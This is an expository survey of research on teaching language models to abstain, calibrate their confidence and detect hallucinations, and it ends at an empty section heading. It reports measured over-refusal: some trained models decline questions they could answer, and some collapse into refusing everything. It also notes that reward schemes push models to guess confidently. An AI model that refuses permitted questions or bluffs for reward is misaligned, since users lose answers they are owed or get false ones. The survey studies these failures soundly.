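The simplest method is to ask a model many questions, note which ones it gets wrong, and fine-tune it to decline those. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this with three open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, asking each model every training question once. In one version, they kept the correct answer for questions the model had got right and replaced it with a phrase such as "It is not known" for the rest. In another, they kept every correct answer and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

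The first version was tested on short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. Before training, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA got 41.5% of these right and 58.5% wrong. After training, it got 38.3% right and 5.7% wrong, and declined the remaining 56%. These questions came from the same subject areas as the training data. In areas left out of training, right answers fell from 34.5% to 23.0% and wrong ones from 65.5% to 7.2%. Training removed about nine tenths of the errors in both cases, but the model lost many more right answers in the unfamiliar areas.

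The three-point loss in familiar areas is a net figure. Refusals removed about seven points of right answers, and fine-tuning restored about four by improving the model's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used the correct answer to every training question, raised accuracy to 66.5%. The share of questions answered correctly was 28 points lower for the model trained to abstain. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether we compare that model with the original or with one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

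Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, drew ten answers per question from Llama 2 7B Chat and counted a trivia question as known only if all ten were right. This standard is strict, since a question that the model gets right 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of the time. By this measure, 45% of the test questions counted as known. After fine-tuning, the model answered 28.6% of all test questions correctly and 6.0% incorrectly. It declined the rest, including more than two fifths of the known questions (19.2% of all test questions).

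Direct preference optimization reduced this over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues used pairs of responses to train the model to prefer a right answer over a refusal when it knew the answer, and a refusal over a wrong answer when it didn't. Right answers rose to 39.3%, while justified refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. Without any training, a prompt telling the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know gave 37.4% right answers and 29.6% justified refusals. Preference training therefore produced nine points more justified refusals than prompting did, without losing right answers overall. This is good evidence that abstention can improve while capability stays about the same.

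### Training a confidence estimate

Researchers can train a model to estimate its confidence and let the user choose the threshold below which it abstains, instead of teaching it to refuse. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) kept the model's knowledge fixed by having the original model give the answers while a copy with a small number of additional trained weights estimated whether each answer was right. They trained versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B on up to about 20,000 graded answers and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with and without the answer options.

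Training a model to estimate its confidence worked almost as well with about 1,000 graded answers as with 20,000. So few examples can't teach a model the content of 57 school and university subjects, so the training must have drawn mainly on information the model already had. Learning to estimate confidence therefore took far fewer examples than learning the answers would have. The estimates were still far from perfect, with an average AUROC of 0.72 in one comparison across six models, below the 0.81 of the two-level version in the hundred-birthdays example.

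Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a single model to give both an answer and a confidence. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their reward subtracts a penalty, the squared gap between the reported confidence q and the outcome a, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

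R = a − (q − a)².

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting the true chance, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the model also gains by finding an answer more likely to be right. If its answer has a 40% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.16 for reporting 40% and −0.20 for reporting 100%. Switching to an answer with a 70% chance and reporting 70% raises the expected reward to 0.49.

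Both parts of the reward are necessary. If only the squared penalty counted, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, honestly reported as 40%, would lose 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing. The logarithmic loss used in pretraining has this problem even when the model also earns a point for being right. An honest report of 40% has an expected loss of 0.67, which is more than the 0.4 the model expects to earn for correctness. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The squared penalty, combined with the point for correctness, avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

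The team trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. These were the results on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets:

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Calibration gap | Accuracy on other datasets | AUROC | Calibration gap |
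|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 points | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 points | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 points |

The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Confidence training lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. Discrimination transferred almost completely to the other datasets, but calibration did so only partly, as with P(IK).

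The results were more mixed when the team trained on math problems. Accuracy again stayed about the same, and AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67. A variant first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for correctness. Damani and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training made the model lose other skills.

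### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can also reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and found that this preserved abstention where the usual reward drove it to nearly zero. Under this reward, Chow's rule is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If abstaining earns r instead of 0, the threshold is (1 + r)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting r controls the trade-off between right answers and errors, and that larger models lose less accuracy.

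In practice, training can overshoot the threshold and make a model abstain too often. GRPO, a common algorithm, draws a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that groups containing only errors and refusals had the most influence on abstention early in training. Refusals always earn more than errors in these groups, so they are reinforced even if the model could have learned to answer the question. With small training batches, Llama 3.1 8B soon refused every question. Once every response in a group is a refusal, they all earn the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

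Gao and colleagues' remedy is to reward a refusal only if the group contains no right answer, and otherwise to penalize it as heavily as an error. They also begin with a phase in which half of the questions reward only right answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, then tested it on new questions from the same source and on biomedical questions:

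| Training | Searches: right | Declined | Wrong | Biomedical: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 65.6% | 6.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% |
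| Method of Gao and colleagues | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% |

Gao and colleagues' method gives more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. But compared with the model trained on the same questions and rewarded only for right answers, it gave 13.6 points fewer right answers on the searches and 27 points fewer wrong ones. One in three of its refusals therefore replaced a right answer. Random refusals would have done so more than half the time, so the refusals do reflect some knowledge of the model's limits.

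Whether this method beats the fixed reward depends on how heavily errors count. On the searches, it gives 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it scores higher if an error cancels one right answer but lower if an error cancels three. With Qwen2.5 7B, it scored lower even when an error canceled only one. Much of the difference between the two methods is therefore in how cautious they make the model. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the reward for abstaining based on the model's confidence, estimated from its sampled responses. This preserved accuracy but beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

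The mix of training questions can also cause a collapse. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on questions about facts that change over time, such as who was married to an actress in a given year. The model was given a text and had to notice when it did not settle the answer. This tests whether a model can recognize unanswerable questions, not whether it can recognize the boundary of its own knowledge. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model recognized 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions and wrongly declined 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones. When half of the training questions were unanswerable, it declined all 2,866 test questions, because declining was much easier to learn than finding answers.

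### Judging questions or recognizing topics

Training can sharply reduce a model's errors without teaching it to judge whether it knows the answer to a particular question. The model may only learn to decline whole topics, like the system that withheld the birthdays of all obscure people. Researchers need additional controls to tell which of the two a model has learned.

In one such control, Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades in the training data but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones, so the estimator could learn only which kinds of questions the model tended to get wrong. It still did about as well as a probe on the original hidden states, but significantly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. The estimates therefore depended on both the kind of question and whether the answer fit the question.

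Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on labels that recorded what other models knew. When trained on labels of its own knowledge, it correctly answered or rightly declined 74.8% of the test questions. This fell to 69.0% with labels from Mistral 7B and 61.9% with labels from Baichuan 2 7B. The drop suggests that training had linked refusals to the model's own knowledge. But the other models' labels also marked more questions as unknown, so some of the drop may come from declining more often. A cleaner control would keep the proportion of refusals the same.

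Another control is to train on a different subject. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tried to improve Llama 3 8B's confidence in science by training it on 651 science examples, and compared this with training on the same number of examples from geography or from all subjects. Science training doubled the gap between the model's average confidence in its right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152 on a logarithmic scale, but geography training raised it almost as much, to 0.133. Science training also did not measurably improve how well confidence separated right science answers from wrong ones. A larger gap between the averages doesn't help if the two groups of scores still overlap as much. The margins of error were wide enough to hide a sizable improvement, so this is only weak evidence against subject-specific training.

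Tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions can't distinguish judgement from a general habit of refusing. Zhang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model declined more than 99% of the questions in three such tests, including a question about the lifespan of an invented animal, but a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The same problem affects Cheng and colleagues' test of transfer from trivia to Natural Questions. Their best model answered correctly or rightly declined 72.3% of the questions, compared with 61.5% for prompting. But only about a quarter of the answers counted as known under their strict standard, so always declining would have scored 75.4%.

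Over-refusal is easier to see when a model is tested on new questions that it can mostly answer. Gao and colleagues used multiple-choice science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B got 81.7% of them right before training. After training on Natural Questions with Zhang and colleagues' method, the model declined 87.8% of the science questions. With Gao and colleagues' own method, it declined only 9.1% and still got 80.0% right, and its wrong answers fell from 18.0% to 10.9%. Trained abstention can therefore carry over to a new subject and format, but this depends heavily on the training method. Kapoor and colleagues' confidence estimates also worked about as well on the social sciences as on other subjects, although their training data included almost no social science. These tests used English questions and open models with at most 13 billion parameters.

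In Zhou and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 1.5B went from declining most questions to answering nearly all of them, and was poor at telling answerable from unanswerable questions both before and after training. Before training, it declined 83% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading test, but also 71% of the answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on questions about time, it declined 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions and 4 of the 1,469 answerable ones.

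Training that doesn't involve abstention can also make models less likely to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on grade-school math made models more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool was available. Preference training reduced the problem but made the models less useful. In Ravikumar's account, rewarding only right answers teaches a model to always produce something, and the model keeps doing so on tasks where it should decline.

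## The claim that knowing one's limits takes less computation, 2023 to 2025

Models rewarded only for right answers learn to guess, but base models invent facts before anyone rewards them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first posted in November 2023, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a well-trained base model has to do this for certain kinds of facts. In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two of Kalai's colleagues at OpenAI made a wider argument about hallucination. In its announcement of that work, OpenAI claimed that knowing one's limits takes much less computation than being accurate.

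### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new sums, but it can't infer what Wilkins ate from what other people ate. The setting is otherwise favorable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world doesn't change, and the model generates text without a prompt.

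A base model learns to imitate its training text, including how often new facts appear in it. Suppose 20% of future documents would contain a fact that is missing from the training data, such as what someone ate for lunch. A model that imitates the text well must then include unfamiliar claims in about 20% of the documents it generates. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones it could produce, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

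Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how often they will turn up. If a fact appears in only one training document, it would be new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of documents with such a fact therefore estimates the chance that the next document will contain a new one.

With n training documents, Kalai and Vempala proved that the hallucination rate is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

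(share of facts that appear once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are tiny for large collections and facts with very many false alternatives. This version of the bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The paper also proves versions with weaker assumptions.

A model is calibrated here if, for any probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in the training text. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never hallucinate, but it would give those facts all of its probability when they make up only 80% of new text. It would be miscalibrated by at least 20 points, enough to lower the bound to zero. The bound is close to the best possible, because a calibrated model can memorize the training facts, spread the remaining probability evenly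 over everything else, and hallucinate at a rate no higher than the share of facts that appear once.

The bound does not explain errors in arithmetic, or errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Titles of published papers usually appear in several places, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong attribution of the paper to Andrej Karpathy needs another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

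Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in experiments that the exact influence of one-time facts and miscalibration on hallucination varied a great deal with the model and the data. A model hallucinated less when they deliberately miscalibrated it by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well. One limitation, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, is that this framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

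### From generating to judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to prompts, "I don't know" responses and all kinds of errors. They start from the premise that a model can avoid generating errors only if it can, in effect, tell valid responses from invalid ones. They therefore use the generator to classify responses as valid or invalid, and relate its classification errors to its generation errors.

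The judge takes a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors drawn evenly from all E possible errors. It accepts a response if the model gives that response a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. For a birthday, E is 364. If V is the number of valid responses, then

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ,

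where δ is the model's miscalibration at this one threshold. V is 1 if only the right date is valid and 2 if "I don't know" is valid too.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistakes separately. When the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability of more than 1/E. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model generates the accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

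The judge's other mistake is to reject valid responses. Suppose 20% of the training text consists of responses to which the model gives a probability of 1/E or less. Valid responses are half of the test, so rejecting these adds 10 points to the judge's error rate. If δ is zero, the model itself must also generate low-probability responses 20% of the time. Since each has a probability of at most 1/E, the valid ones have a total probability of at most V/E. The rest of the 20% are errors, again about twice the 10 points added to the judge's error rate.

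Pretraining tends to make δ small. Let A be the share of the model's own responses that are above the threshold, and B the share of training responses that are. Then δ is the gap between A and B. Now multiply the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a factor s, and rescale everything to add up to one. The training loss changes by

−B ln s + ln(sA + 1 − A),

and the slope of this expression at s = 1 is A − B. So δ is the size of the slope of the training loss, and if it isn't zero, a slight rescaling would reduce the loss. With A at 90% and B at 80%, for example, the loss keeps falling until s reaches about 0.44, where the model's share also becomes 80%. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end its training with a small δ.

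When a model is calibrated in this sense, generating with few errors implies judging with few errors, so judging is no harder than generating. This does not by itself show that a model can easily know its limits, because the errors to be judged are drawn at random, whereas a model deciding when to abstain has to judge the answers it would actually give.

Suppose a model has learned only that a stranger was born in March. It gives each of the 31 dates in March a probability of 1/31, so the judge accepts all of them and rejects the rest of the year. The judge therefore accepts the right date and rejects 334 of the 364 wrong ones, scoring about 96% on the test. When the model generates a date, however, it is wrong 30 times in 31. The judge accepts all these wrong dates because they are in March, so a model that relied on it to decide when to abstain would always answer.

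The reduction also covers errors caused by a poor model rather than by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give the number if it knew. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason in writing, spells the word out and correctly counts one. Better reasoning removed the error, but DeepSeek-V3 could also have avoided it by declining to answer, as the prompt allowed.

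### Knowing who was not in the data

For arbitrary facts with prompts, such as questions about birthdays, Kalai and colleagues proved a bound with explicit numbers. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of a base model's responses that are errors is at least

sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

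With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong birthdays, the lower bound on the error rate is about 0.18 minus δ for 100 million examples and about 0.08 minus δ for a million. For 100,000 examples the bound is below zero, so it rules out no error rate. The paper also describes a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 0.20 for 100 million examples, so the two bounds are close for large collections.

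This model memorizes every birthday in the training data, including those that appear only once, and errs only on people whose birthdays are missing from the data. For such a person, it says "I don't know" at the same rate as the training text, and otherwise picks a date at random. When people write that they don't know a birthday, they are describing the limits of their own knowledge, and a base model that imitates them well will say it as often as they do.

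To behave this way, the model must already separate the people whose birthdays appeared in its training text from everyone else. It could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" for everyone else, which would take only a lookup in a list of names. However, if the training text always gave a date, δ would rise to about 0.2, because the model would no longer imitate the text. In this setting, then, recognizing the boundary of knowledge takes almost no computation, and the errors occur because pretraining rewards imitation. Kalai and colleagues accordingly hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate.

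An experiment with DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a post-trained model can also fail to use evidence of its own ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the correct date is in the autumn. The disagreement between the answers is a good sign that the model doesn't know, and finding it took only two extra attempts, although someone had to compare the answers.

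### Knowing no Māori

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, says that being calibrated "requires much less computation than being accurate" and refers readers to the paper for this. It also argues that smaller models can be intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations, since a small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be.

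The September 2025 paper contains no theorem comparing the two amounts of computation. It comes closest in remarking that a model with no knowledge of the language can achieve a δ of zero by giving every response the same probability. The uniform distribution also meets Kalai and Vempala's stricter condition, which applies at every level of probability. Calibration in this sense therefore requires neither training data nor any computation about the question.

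But uniform probabilities are useless for deciding when to answer. A model that gives all 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated but wrong 99.7% of the time, and like the flat version in the example of the hundred birthdays, it has no discrimination. So the fact that calibration takes little computation is no evidence that discrimination does too. Requiring a model to be calibrated on many subgroups would make its confidence more informative, but for a rich collection of subgroups, meeting that requirement is as hard as learning the patterns themselves.

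OpenAI's Māori example is more convincing, and it concerns discrimination, meaning the ability to tell questions a model can answer from those it can't. A small model that can't answer any questions in Māori only has to recognize the language to decline them, which takes far less knowledge than answering. It loses no right answers by doing so. A model that can answer some Māori questions would lose all of those right answers if it followed the same rule.

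A rough calculation shows where the difficulty is greatest. Suppose a system gets a share a of its answers right, and that nothing about the questions indicates which ones. Marking the right answers then takes

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information per question. This is zero if the system gets everything wrong, 0.29 if it gets 5% right, and 0.97 if it gets 40% right. It reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%, then falls again to 0.29 at 95% and zero at 100%. A fluent speaker of Māori would therefore also have an easy time. The small model has an advantage because it knows nothing of the language, and it would lose that advantage if it learned a little, while remaining just as small.

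Real questions contain some clues about which answers will be right, such as how familiar a name is, so marking them usually takes less information than this calculation suggests. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to find the marks. Still, it explains how OpenAI's example can be correct without supporting the general claim. Total ignorance of a subject is easy to spot from the subject alone, while partial knowledge requires judgements about individual questions.

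### A question that is visibly out of reach

In an appendix, Kalai and colleagues describe questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is an encrypted message and the model doesn't have the key. The original messages are random, so the model can't use patterns in them to find the answer. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can distinguish a correct pair of original and encrypted messages from a mismatched pair much better than chance.

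They express this with a number β between 0 and 1. A judge that tests such pairs breaks the encryption to degree β if its error rate is at most (1 − β)/2, so a β of zero is guessing and a β of one is perfect. If M is the number of possible messages and the model's judge doesn't break the encryption to degree β, the model produces wrong decryptions with a probability of at least

1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ.

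If there are a million possible messages, β is 0.01 and δ is zero, a model is wrong at least 99% of the time. More computing power helps only if it can break the encryption.

The model can avoid all of these errors by declining, and the form of the question is enough to show that it should. A rule that declines any request to decrypt a message without a key takes almost no computation, but whoever adopts it must know or assume that the encryption is secure. This is the paper's clearest example of a limit that is easier to recognize than to overcome.

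Yet judging a particular decryption is still as hard as it could be. Given a proposed message, the model can't do better than chance at telling whether it is the right one. It can only tell that its own guess is almost certainly wrong, because any guess would be. A detector based on this would have an AUROC of 0.5 on decryption questions alone, and would work very well on a mixture of decryption and simple arithmetic. (With other hard problems, judging a particular answer is easy. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors to check them, so a system could try to answer and abstain if the check failed.)

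Abstaining takes little computation in both the Māori and the decryption examples because the system cannot answer any question in an easily recognized class. Neither example shows whether abstaining is as easy when the system can answer only some of the questions in a class.

### Confidence targets

Even if a model could recognize its limits, it might still guess instead of admitting them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, so a guess could never score worse than "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations.

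Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions of the main tests and not only in specialized tests of hallucination. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is Chow's rule with the threshold stated to the model, since these scores make answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The first version of the paper misprints the second of these as 2.)

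A stated target also makes it possible for one model to do best at every level of caution. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model wins under some penalties and a bold one under others. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioral calibration for answering exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the stated target, whatever the target is. Unlike δ, scores of this kind depend on discrimination. The versions of the system that gave 100 birthdays would score as follows if they followed the rule, with a version that always answers for comparison:

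| Version | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | −20 | −140 | −500 |
| Flat (0.4 throughout) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level (0.7 and 0.1) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect (1 and 0) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Good calibration is enough to avoid a negative score on average, and the points above zero come from discrimination.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

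These figures also give some evidence about discrimination. If a model with o4-mini's accuracy had answered a random 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% of the full set right and 36% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered the same share and got 22% right. If it would have got 24% right by answering every question, it kept nearly all of its right answers while declining more than half of the questions. But OpenAI's post doesn't report how accurate it would be without abstaining. Because it is a newer model than o4-mini, it might have got more than 24% right, in which case its abstentions lost more right answers than this comparison suggests.

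Under a target of 0.5, gpt-5-thinking-mini's responses would score −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's would score −51. Under a target of 0.75, the scores would be −56 and −201. A program that always said "I don't know" would score zero, which is higher than both models at either target. Nobody had told the models about these penalties. They might have abstained more if told, but that depends on whether a model can adjust its behavior to a stated target.

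### Following a stated target

A later version of the proposal gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the confidence threshold for answering is still t. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that Kalai and colleagues tried this version on four leading models. All four abstained more as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9, they all scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

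Moon tested the idea on 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of four post-training procedures. At a target of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Changing the target had much less effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but it lowered the abstention rate by less than one point with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

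One possible explanation is that the models had no usable estimate of their chance of being right, and Moon tested this by supplying one. The models saw one of their own answers, a stated probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule, then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the target scores 0 and following the rule exactly scores 1, they averaged 0.04. These models failed at the easy part of Chow's rule, comparing two numbers, even when both numbers were in the prompt.

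A program outside the model can make that comparison instead. Moon tried this with P(True), the model's judgement of whether its answer is correct, after recalibrating it on questions with known answers. When those questions came from the same sources as the test, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a target of 0.5. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse than the instruction at a target of 0.75, because the recalibrated estimate did not transfer to the new questions.

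Training can also teach a model to follow a confidence target. In earlier attempts, models trained with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same question, ignored the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that GRPO was removing information about the size of the penalty for errors, because it divides each group's rewards by their spread. If two of eight responses are right and six are wrong, the right ones get a value of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

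He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread. But the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets could then dominate the training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets, which doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 math and general-knowledge examples and evaluated it on eight tests. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. This was still below the at least 90% accuracy required at the highest target.

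## Proofs that detecting errors can be as hard as learning the truth, 2025 to 2026

Kalai and colleagues proved that generating valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether statements are valid. Earlier the same year, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved a seemingly opposite result in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their setting, a program can always learn to generate true statements, but often no program can learn to tell whether another program makes errors. The two results are compatible because the judge sees different information and the generator has a different task in each.

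### Generating without knowing the whole truth

The setting comes from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which adapted a model of language learning that Mark Gold proposed in 1967. A language here is any infinite set of strings. The learner has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An opponent secretly picks one candidate as the true language and shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner never sees an example of a string outside the true language and never finds out whether its own outputs are right.

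Gold's learner has to name the true language. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it never detects that it has reached that point. In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that this is possible exactly when each candidate language L has a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L such that no candidate strictly smaller than L contains the whole set. Many simple families of languages fail this condition.

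Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead asked the learner to output new strings from the true language, again with no errors after some point. They proved this is possible for every numbered list of candidates. The learner can move to smaller and smaller candidates until its outputs are correct, but it may then produce only a narrow part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the example of a true language that contains every string. A program that outputs only strings of even length succeeds but misses infinitely many others.

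Karbasi and colleagues treat each candidate as a possible world and its strings as the statements true in that world. Their detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether a particular model could output any given statement. At each step, it gives a verdict on whether any of the model's possible outputs is false, and these verdicts must be right from some point on.

They proved that such a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the true world. If a learner can identify it, a detector only has to compare the model's outputs with that world, checking more of them at each step. Conversely, if a detector exists, a learner can test each candidate world as if it were a model, and guess the lowest-numbered world that contains every statement shown so far and in which the detector finds no errors. The learner rules out a world that lacks a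 true statement once the opponent shows that statement, and a world that contains a false statement once the detector settles on the right verdict. Only finitely many worlds come before the true one on the list, so the guess is eventually right.

### The integer example

Suppose the statements are integers, and the true ones are either all the integers or all the integers up to some positive limit n. The negative integers are true in every case, so a generator that always names a new one succeeds without ever making an error or learning whether there is a limit.

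Suppose a detector has to judge a model that can output any integer. The model errs if and only if there is a limit. The opponent shows 1 and then 0, −1, −2 and so on, as though the limit were 1. Each time the detector outputs "errs", the opponent shows the next positive integer and then resumes counting down from where it stopped.

If the detector gives the verdict "errs" only finitely often, the positive integers stop at some n. That n is the limit, so the model does err, and the detector is wrong forever after its last "errs". If it gives that verdict infinitely often, every positive integer eventually appears, so there is no limit and the detector has been wrong infinitely often. So no detector succeeds. In Angluin's terms, the set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside a smaller world that stops at the largest of them, or at 1 if none is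 positive.

Narrowing down the possibilities may not help detect errors. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) let the learner make k guesses at once, one of which must be right. They proved that this is possible exactly when the list of candidates can be split into k lists, each of which a learner could handle with one guess. For the integers, two guesses are enough, because from some point on either "all of them" or "those up to the largest shown so far" is right. But the model errs under one guess and not under the other, so the detector still can't tell whether the model errs.

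With finitely many candidate worlds, detection in the limit is always possible, but it may take arbitrarily long. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length. A detector judging a model that outputs every string has to wait for a string of odd length, which could still appear no matter how many even-length strings the detector has received. For generation, they proved that for any finite list of candidates, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough.

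Detection becomes possible when the detector also sees labeled errors. Suppose the opponent must eventually show every integer, correctly labeled true or false. The detector can answer "no errors" until it sees an integer labeled false that the model could output, and "errs" from then on. If the limit is n, then n + 1 eventually appears labeled false, and if there is no limit, no integer is ever labeled false. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this method works for every numbered list of worlds. An answer of "errs" is certain, but "no errors" is always provisional.

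Even without labels, a system can abstain safely. Asked whether 50 is true, it can answer yes if it has seen 50 or a larger number, and otherwise abstain. Like the never-wrong learners of the 1980s, it makes no errors, though it may abstain on many true statements. It only has to look up the largest number in its evidence, which it can do without knowing whether the truth has a limit. The impossibility result applies to auditing everything a model could output, which is harder than deciding when to abstain.

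### Why the two results are compatible

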